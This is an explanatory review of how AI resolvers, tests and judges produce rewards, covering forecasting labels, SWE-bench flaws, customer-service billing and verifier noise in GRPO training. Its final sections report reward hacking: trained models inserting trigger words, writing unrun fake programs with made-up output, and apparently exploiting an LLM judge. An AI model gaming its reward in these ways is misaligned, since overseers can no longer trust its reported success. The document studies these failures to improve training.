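| Mentions (whether somebody says a given word) | 52 | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4% | 25.9% |
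| Economics | 21 | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20.0% |

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a similar pattern in an earlier test. A resolver built on GPT-4o matched 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, including 99.7% of those on sports, 85.0% on crypto and 84.3% on politics. Every market had drawn more than $100,000 in trading, so the press had probably covered most of the events well. Kota also points out that Chainlink did not exclude outcomes the model could have memorised in training.

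Chainlink noticed confusion about time more than any other weakness. The model struggled to count how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in March, or to tell whether an interest-rate announcement came before a GDP report. Rewriting questions with explicit dates helped. Sports questions mostly don't have this problem because a match has a clear end and an official score.

These differences matter because developers don't train models mainly on sports questions. The questions in *Future-as-Label* were about politics, economics and company affairs, and Kota's ensemble was right on about 76% of its questions in those three categories combined. That figure doesn't apply directly to *Future-as-Label*, since Turtel and colleagues used a different model with more sources and discarded the doubtful cases. But it is a reason not to quote a resolver's overall accuracy for a dataset with a different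 mix of subjects.

Because Kota treats Kalshi's rulings as correct, some of the models' apparent errors may be Kalshi's. Kalshi's staff probably make far fewer mistakes than these models did, so their mistakes can't explain most of the 17% gap. They could matter, though, for questions with unclear wording.

### Why three models were little better than one

If three resolvers are each right with probability p, and their errors have nothing to do with one another, a majority vote is right with probability

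$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If p is 0.82, that gives 91%. Kota's majority vote scored 82.9%, and even the weighted vote got only twelve more questions right than the best single model.

Using the models together did not help because they made many of the same mistakes. Kota measured how closely each pair's errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both models erred on exactly the same questions. The three pairs scored 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions.

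Kota suggests that the models share blind spots because their training data overlaps. The experiment's design must also be partly responsible, since all three models read the same sources, and when the search didn't return the decisive article, none of them saw it. Resolvers that search separately might make less similar errors, though they would still be searching much the same web.

Kota also had the models debate. Each model first ruled alone, then received the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. Accuracy after the debate was 76.1%, lower than that of any single model working alone. Kota's explanation is that a confident but mistaken model can lead a correct one to change its answer, because a dispute over ambiguous evidence can't be settled by checking a step, as a dispute over arithmetic can.

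That probably happened in some cases, but it can't explain the drop. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers in the second round, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. But the debating system got about 80 fewer questions right than a plain majority vote.

Most of the gap must have existed before the debate started. When all three models agreed in the first round of the debate experiment, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous rulings in the voting experiment. The two experiments used different first-round prompts, and the debate version included an instruction to rule "based only on the evidence provided". This may have stopped the models from using what they already knew to fill in missing evidence. It is fair to conclude that debate didn't help, and that a small change in the prompt may have lowered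 accuracy more than the arguments did.

### Which rulings to trust

Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. Kota's majority vote was right on 88.3% of the 978 questions where all three models agreed, but on only 57.8% of the 211 where they split. Stated confidence helped to separate correct unanimous rulings from wrong ones. The models were right on 97.9% of the 563 questions (47% of the total) where they were unanimous and their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

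On split votes, confidence barely predicted accuracy, which was 56.5% when average confidence was high and 58.2% when it was low. A developer with a single resolver can't see these splits, so a filter based on that resolver's confidence may let some of these cases through.

A developer could accept the confident, unanimous rulings and send the rest to people. Kota chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so the cut-off might be slightly less accurate on new ones. The larger difficulty is that, with 50,000 questions, people would still have to rule on more than 26,000, which would take about 5,700 hours at 13 minutes each.

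Discarding those questions takes no effort, but it skews the dataset toward subjects that models can resolve easily. Keeping them would mean accepting labels that were right only about 70% of the time in Kota's data.

Even checking every split vote would miss most of the errors. The majority vote was wrong on about 203 questions, and the three models had agreed on about 114 of these.

### When the search finds nothing

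Many of these unanimous errors seem to come from treating missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. One question, which Kalshi had resolved as yes, was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models had sources that put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate version. All three models worked out that the total would probably pass the threshold, but they ruled no because no source confirmed that a bill had been signed.

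Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would go above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It did, but the search had returned only ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024, with no actual prices. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast can't show that the index passed that level, but then ruled that it hadn't. They made the same mistake on a question about the actor Glen Powell hosting *Saturday Night Live*. He did host an episode, but none of the ten articles mentioned it.

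Bosse and colleagues found the error in agents that could search for themselves. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of the additions. The answer was in a searchable government database. Most agents have trouble with sites that require filling in a form or clicking to load the data, and with extracting figures from long PDFs.

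Finding nothing is sometimes good evidence. If the United States had attacked Greenland, as Bosse and colleagues point out, everyone would have heard. Let p be the probability of the event before the search, and d the probability that the search would find a report if the event had happened. If false reports never turn up, then the probability that it happened anyway, after an empty search, is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

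Suppose an event has a prior probability of 30%. If a search would find evidence of it 99% of the time when it had happened, an empty search lowers the probability to 0.4%, and ruling no is reasonable. If a search would find that evidence only half the time, the probability is still 18% after an empty search, so nearly one in five no rulings would be wrong.

This error is systematic because it falls mainly on events that few people report. Training on such labels rewards a policy for forecasting no too often on obscure subjects. The size of the bias is uncertain. Kota gives four examples of questions that all three models got wrong. All four were false negatives, but Kota picked them as illustrations. In Bosse and colleagues' random sample, one of the two wrong yes-or-no rulings was a false positive and the other was a false negative.

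Some of these mistakes have simple remedies. A program can look up the S&P 500 from a price service, and Kota recommends using such a service instead of a search engine for questions about prices. Kota also recommends letting each model answer that the evidence is insufficient. The unanimous no on the Medicaid question might then have become one no and two abstentions, and the question would have gone to a person. This only helps if models use the option, though, and the Gemini agents' record on annulments suggests that some rarely would.

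### Questions that traders had disputed

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions whose proposed answers had been disputed at least once. Each model could search the web and ruled on every question three times, with the majority answer taken as its ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final UMA resolution on 89.6% of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen Max on 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%, GPT-4o on 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o designed for web search on 71.4%.

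Surprisingly, the models did better on disputed questions than Kota's models did on ordinary ones. Newer models and better searching may explain some of the difference. Many disputes are also about proposals made too early, and those questions are easy once the event is over. A less welcome possibility is that the models found the answer. Wen and colleagues told them in the prompt to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model could still have come across a report of the ruling.

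High agreement also shows only that a model matches UMA's rulings, including disputed ones. On whether Zelensky wore a suit, a model would have had to answer no to agree with UMA, and would have been marked wrong for siding with the BBC. Since UMA's voters are themselves trying to guess the majority, a model could score well by predicting their votes.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which questions would be disputed. They mixed 549 disputed questions with 549 undisputed ones and showed the models only the rules and dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, classifying 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the wording isn't decisive, and that disputes come mainly from unfolding events and conflicting reports.

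The result shows that a developer shouldn't expect a model to predict which questions will be disputed just by reading their rules. It is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, since many of the undisputed questions may have been just as vague. The models also had only twelve worked examples to learn from.

### Noticing that a question is over

In all of these tests, someone had already determined that the question was ready to resolve. A system that trains on live events may have to detect this itself, because many questions settle well before their deadline. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by replaying real news to AI agents on a simulated clock.

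Jin and colleagues had each agent watch 60 Polymarket questions for 45 days. Events settled 27 of them, and the other 33 stayed open. The agent could search the news but couldn't see market prices or rulings. To answer a question, it had to claim that the question was already decided and say which way. It could make only one claim per question and couldn't withdraw it. The test ran over three periods between March and June 2026, with 81 settled questions in all.

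A correct claim earned full credit at the moment the outcome was decided, and less the further it was from that moment. A claim a day late earned 0.61, while a claim a day early earned only 0.14, because an early claim is closer to a forecast than a ruling. If C is the total credit, n the number of claims and m the number of settled questions, the score out of 100 works out as

$$100 \times \frac{2C}{n+m}.$$

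Wrong claims and claims on open questions add to n without adding to C, and missed questions are already counted in m.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna had the best average score, 20.0, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 terra reached 16.8. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus each reached 13.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 5.2. Each of these scores comes from the wake-up method that worked best for that model, such as waking on a fixed schedule or after a sleep the model chose. The lowest score for any combination of model and method was 0.0, from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on a fixed schedule.

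An agent can score 20 without being right 20% of the time. If it made 81 claims, it could get that score with about 16 perfectly timed claims and 65 worthless ones, or by calling all 81 settled questions correctly but a little over three days late each time. In training, the first agent would fill the dataset with false labels, while the second would only delay the updates.

Jin and colleagues found that the choice of model explained 44% of the variation in scores among the five strongest models, with most of the rest coming from differences between repeated runs. That suggests a stronger model could score considerably higher. They chose models cheap enough to run over simulated weeks, and left out the stronger GPT-5.6 sol because cheaper models in the same family could already use up $20 in one run. None of these tests of resolvers included the most capable models of late 2026, so a developer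 who can afford the best model available would probably see lower error rates than those reported here. Cost matters less for a resolver that rules once, after a question has closed, than for one that has to watch the news for 45 days.

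## Outcomes the agent itself produces: software, customer service and paid work

Unlike a forecaster, who can't influence the temperature in Dallas, an agent that repairs a program, answers a customer or designs a ring produces the outcome itself and is judged on whether it did the job. The person who asked for the work usually knows roughly what they want but writes down only part of it. Whoever computes the reward therefore needs some other test of success, which may not match what that person wanted.

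### Software: when the tests pass

SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems, grades agents with automatic tests. Each problem is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the agent changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set checks the fix, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

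The tests define this criterion completely in code, so the resolver has nothing to interpret. The ambiguity is in the text of the issue, which may allow several reasonable fixes. The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and the tests may accept only one.

OpenAI tried to weed out such problems in 2024. It had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

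- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the fix. One issue asked for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue didn't ask for. An issue about the maths library SymPy describes one missing root of an equation. The developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three.
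- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one likely reason a strong model keeps failing. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the 500, and all of them had passed the first review.

A model can still pass a test like this if it has already learned what the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, need an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter in version 4.1.

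In training, an unstated requirement produces misleading rewards. Suppose four attempts at the type-hint problem all work, but only one happens to give its function the required name, `get_annotation`. Under the version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's mean reward, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, so the update makes three working fixes less likely.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review. Five engineers reviewed each of these, and they judged 249 broken (34.1% of the public problems). A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final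 decision, found 200 broken problems.

Yet the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If the engineers are right, a model with that score must have passed broken problems that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Only 9.4% of the benchmark's problems had thin tests, which let an incomplete fix through, as the engineers' most common label. The model must also have passed some problems with other faults, such as overly strict tests or missing instructions, presumably by guessing or from memory.

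Thin tests are a problem in SWE-bench Verified as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which an attacker kept trying to get a patch (a set of code changes) known to be wrong past the tests. The attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled problems, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. On R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, the figure was at least 25%. These are the shares of problems with a gap in their tests. The share of ordinary passes that are wrong could be much lower, because most agents aren't looking for the gap.

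When language models wrote extra tests to remedy this, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's official code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have accepted 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

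After adjusting for the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when scores were based on maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment is rough because, with only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%. But some adjustment is fair, since maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their predecessors, about what is good enough.

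Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. Whether those faults matter depends on who wants the work. A company that needs a prototype quickly may not care, so METR also counted patches that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

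The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer comments. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The most recent model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now more than a year old. But a single attempt is the relevant case for training, because the program computes the reward from the patch the agent submits.

### Customer service: when the customer stops writing

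Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers questions from other companies' customers. It charges those companies $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's help page on billing, gives two ways for a conversation to count as resolved. The resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "That helped", and assumed if the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help.

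Customers also leave because they have given up. If a customer frustrated with Fin's answer leaves, Intercom bills for a resolution unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a human. With one optional setting, a conversation also counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person but doesn't supply the details Fin requests.

Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. A post on its user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this misses customers who phone or send a new email instead. The rules are also easy to misremember. Intercom told clients at an event that a reply from a human colleague after Fin's answer would cancel the charge, and had to correct this in another forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

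Zendesk, a competitor, uses a language model to check the silent conversations. Under rules it introduced on May 18, 2026, the model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a message and judges whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If so, the conversation is a "verified resolution" and counts towards the client's bill. If not, it is a "contained resolution" and is free. By Zendesk's account, its earlier rules also had a 72-hour wait and an AI check, but the AI checked whether the answer was relevant.

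The new check is closer to what a customer wants, but the model's only input is the text of the conversation. If an agent promises a refund that never arrives, and the customer phones the bank instead of writing back, the conversation still looks like a success.

Neither company's rules include an estimate of how many silent customers had given up, so customer service has no equivalent of METR's figure. In an experiment on Intercom's Fin website, researchers delayed Fin's answers by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations, and the resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the rise came from assumed resolutions, which the researchers had expected because people who have to wait are more likely to leave. Confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points, so a short wait may improve some customers' opinion of the answer. But with a reward based on the overall rate, most of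 the credit for the delay would have come from people leaving.

Intercom uses predicted resolutions in training. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, told the podcast Chain of Thought in early 2026 that the company had built a "resolution model" to predict whether an answer resolved a customer's query. The prediction replaces the signal from real users and is used in reinforcement learning, along with the answer's length, its formatting and evaluations by other language models. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the resulting model resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says that a large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% after the switch to the new model.

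None of these accounts specifies whether an assumed resolution counts as a success in training. Apex answers faster than its rivals, so the delay effect can't explain its lead over GPT-5.4. Still, a two-point lead is hard to interpret when a pause of a few seconds can change the measure by as much.

The billing rules would also make a poor reward because they count an answer followed by silence as a resolution, but not a clarifying question followed by silence. Since some customers leave no matter what Fin writes, a reward that copied the rules would favor guessing over asking. Intercom's reward presumably doesn't copy them exactly, because Intercom advertises on the Fin website that the newer Apex 2.0 asks for clarification instead of guessing. It also reports there that Apex 2.0 increased confirmed resolutions by 8.6% over the first version, which is more convincing because the customer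 has to write something positive.

Intercom writes the criterion for a resolution, decides when it has been met, and uses the results for both billing and training. Unlike the developer of a forecaster, it also earns 99 cents from each false resolution, at least until its clients notice and complain.

### Paid work: what a reasonable client would accept

Software tests and a customer's silence are of little use for judging an animation or a floor plan. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance platforms. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets each project's brief and accompanying files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's.

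Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They replaced the checklists with one criterion, which is that the agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work." Three judges decide independently and give written reasons, and the majority verdict stands. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

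In one project in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The published summary of the brief doesn't mention prongs, so a checklist based on it could miss this flaw, though anyone paying for a jewellery design would probably notice it.

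"Reasonable client" is an open standard, like "commercially reasonable efforts" in the Johnson & Johnson contract, so its value depends on whether judges apply it consistently. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

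Comparing two agents' work was more demanding. The judges could prefer either agent or call it a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, so they can usually tell better work from worse. It is less clear whether they would agree on the minimum standard for acceptable work.

That threshold matters more now that agents do better. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November, reports 41.3% for the newer model. Judges who accepted 41.3% of the work at random would agree only 52% of the time, so agreement above 90% would be strong evidence of a shared standard. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

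Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole profession's work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer finds out what the brief left unstated.

### An automatic judge for paid work

Three judges, averaging 11.4 minutes each, spend a total of about 34 minutes on one piece of work. At that rate, a single pass of training on 1,000 projects, with four attempts at each, would take nearly 2,300 hours of judging. An automatic judge would make such training practical. The Center for AI Safety built one, an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version.

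The researchers set the agent's threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as the human judges had, which was 3.3%. They then tested it on two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Even if it accepted everything the judges did, about 65% of its acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Opus 4.8 were wrong.

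One of GPT-5.5's projects included a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to find this out, and agents are still unreliable at operating 3D software.

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is useful for tracking progress. Training with GRPO, however, depends on comparing several attempts at the same project, and a judge that ranks models well overall could still score a faked picture above a plainer, honest one.

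### How much of the criterion is written down

| | Software tests | Customer service | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is written | Every test, in code | Rules about messages, silence and handoffs | A brief and a one-sentence standard |
| What is left out | Other valid fixes, and the quality of the code | Whether the customer's problem went away | What professional quality means for each job |
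| Who applies it | A program | The vendor's software, in Zendesk's case with a language model | Three human judges |
| Gap between "passed" and "done" | Maintainers would reject about half of passing patches | No published estimate | An automatic judge accepts 2.3 to 2.9 times as much as human judges do |

A longer or more exact criterion doesn't necessarily give a better ruling. Intercom's billing rules cover more than a dozen situations, but whether a conversation counts as resolved still depends on what the customer does after the answer, which is only indirect evidence of whether the problem was solved. The Remote Labor Index has a very short criterion that covers the right thing, but applying it takes hours of human judgement. Its judges can also see the professional's finished work, which shows much of what the brief leaves unstated.

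In software, a failed test may be more reliable than a passed one. METR had its maintainers review some patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audit shows that it is probably much higher among the hardest problems. But if most failures are genuine, a developer could compromise by letting the tests reject patches and having reviewers check only the ones that pass.

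## What wrong and disputed rulings do to training

A test suite can reject a patch that works or accept one that doesn't. Either mistake gives the policy a wrong reward, but the number of mistakes doesn't reliably predict how much they harm training. In one experiment below, reversing the verifier's rulings on 30% of groups of attempts lowered the model's score by about two percentage points. In another, a verifier with a few predictable errors left the model almost unable to do its task.

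### How errors weaken the signal

Suppose each response is simply right or wrong. Let a be the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, and let b be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − a, and a wrong one with probability b. The difference between these probabilities is

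$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones.

If c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is b + Jc. Every attempt's expected reward includes b, so b cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The expected advantage is then J times the advantage a perfect verifier would give. If one attempt in four is correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7, and the expected advantages shrink to +0.525 and −0.175.

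Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over many updates. In their simplest model, w is the probability that the policy gives a wrong response, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which standard GRPO divides. Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Nothing happens when w is exactly 1, because training can't reinforce a correct response that the policy never produces.

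They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They treated each problem's test result as the correct verdict and flipped it at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-negative rate a | False-positive rate b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
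| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

The model learned whenever J was above zero, barely changed at zero, and collapsed just below it. Rad and colleagues suspect that the response length limit contributed to the collapse. As the model got worse, it may have written responses that ran past the limit, which earned zero reward even if they were heading toward a correct answer.

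In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The division by σ in the equation may explain the difference. With only false negatives (a = 0.7, b = 0), about 4% of the untrained model's responses receive a reward, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal. With only false positives (a = 0, b = 0.7), about 74% receive one, and J/σ is less than half as large. This explanation applies only to the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation.

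Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result. With J = 0.5, for example, training should need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. The experiment supports the prediction about direction. It doesn't show whether the final result would be the same, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

### When random errors do more than slow learning

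Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested an error similar to a wrong label on a forecasting question. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. This reversal changes every reward r in the group to 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage. If it happens with probability f, the expected advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one, so 40% of the signal remains at f = 0.3.

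That was enough for the model to learn nearly as well as it did with correct rewards, which gave an average score of 0.890 on the validation problems. The score stayed within one point of that at every noise rate up to 20%, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change in score at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual attempts seemed to do more harm than reversing them for 10% of whole groups, with final scores of 0.863 and 0.883 respectively. When whole groups are reversed, each group's attempts are ranked either correctly or exactly backwards, while individual reversals scramble the order within a group.

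The main limit on this result is that Plesner and colleagues drew fresh errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong reward on one pass could be offset by a correct one on the next. But a resolver that misreads a question will usually misread it the same way every time.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang tested persistent errors by replacing the reference answers to maths problems with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. The second loss is surprisingly small, perhaps partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were actually right.

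The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with no flipped rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Longer training won't always make up for noise, either. Many training programs penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting model. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong responses then settles where the effect of the reward balances this penalty. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the error rate settles at a higher level however long the policy trains.

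In one case, scores rose even though J was zero. Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen maths model random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, improved by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's improvement mostly disappeared on a newer test. Gupta and Joshi report several competing explanations. One is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore not enough to show that the rulings were sound.

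### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The error rates a and b then stay the same throughout training. A systematic error also depends on some other feature, such as a word or a format, so the rates change as the policy learns to produce or avoid that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added both kinds of error to an otherwise faultless verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which the models initially got right about a fifth of the time. With correct rewards, accuracy rose to around 90%.

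Moderate random noise slowed the models' learning but had little effect on their final performance. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use other formats. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

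Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models soon gave such answers almost every time. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned a reward. That left almost no differences in reward within a group for the models to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

Other verifiers accepted any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could have included either word and still done the sum correctly, and with "Certainly" it mostly did. When the word was "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, didn't run it, and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

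Suppose a model attempts a sum four times. It writes a fake program and gets the wrong answer in the first two attempts, works the sum out correctly in the third, and makes an ordinary mistake in the fourth. A correct verifier gives the third attempt an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. The faulty verifier accepts the first three, so each gets +0.25 and only the fourth gets a negative advantage. Training then makes fake programs more likely, and as they become more common, the advantage for correct arithmetic shrinks.

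Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often the trigger appears before training and from its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct verifier would give to responses containing it. In the group above, the conditional advantage of "python" is −0.25. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared before the policy learned to use them.

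J at the start of training predicts much less. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted close answers, so that the close answers it accepted were either all too high or all too low. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the errors all pushed them in one direction.

Using a correct verifier on every tenth step largely rescued the models that had plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies mostly kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

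These errors were planted in a simple task, but Plesner and colleagues saw something similar with errors that nobody had planted. They replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model that guessed whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they used real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This is consistent with the model exploiting the judge, but they made only one run with each judge and didn't identify a trigger.

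### A forecaster learns to predict the ruling

All attempts at a forecasting question are graded against the same label, and nothing the policy writes can change that label, so including a word like "python" has no effect on it. But random errors in the labels change which forecast earns the most reward on average, whereas they mostly just slow learning in tasks where responses are either right or wrong.

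Let p be the probability of the event. A yes ruling can follow from an event that the resolver recognises or from a non-event that it mistakes for one, so its probability is

$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b = b + Jp.$$

Under a proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score is q. If p is 0.30, a is 0.10 and b is 0.02, the best forecast is 0.284, which is close enough to p for most purposes. If the resolver misses half of the events and never records one that didn't happen, the best forecast is 0.15. The earlier bitcoin example, in which a 0.3 chance of a sale led to a best forecast of 0.18, uses the same formula with a = 0.4 and b = 0.

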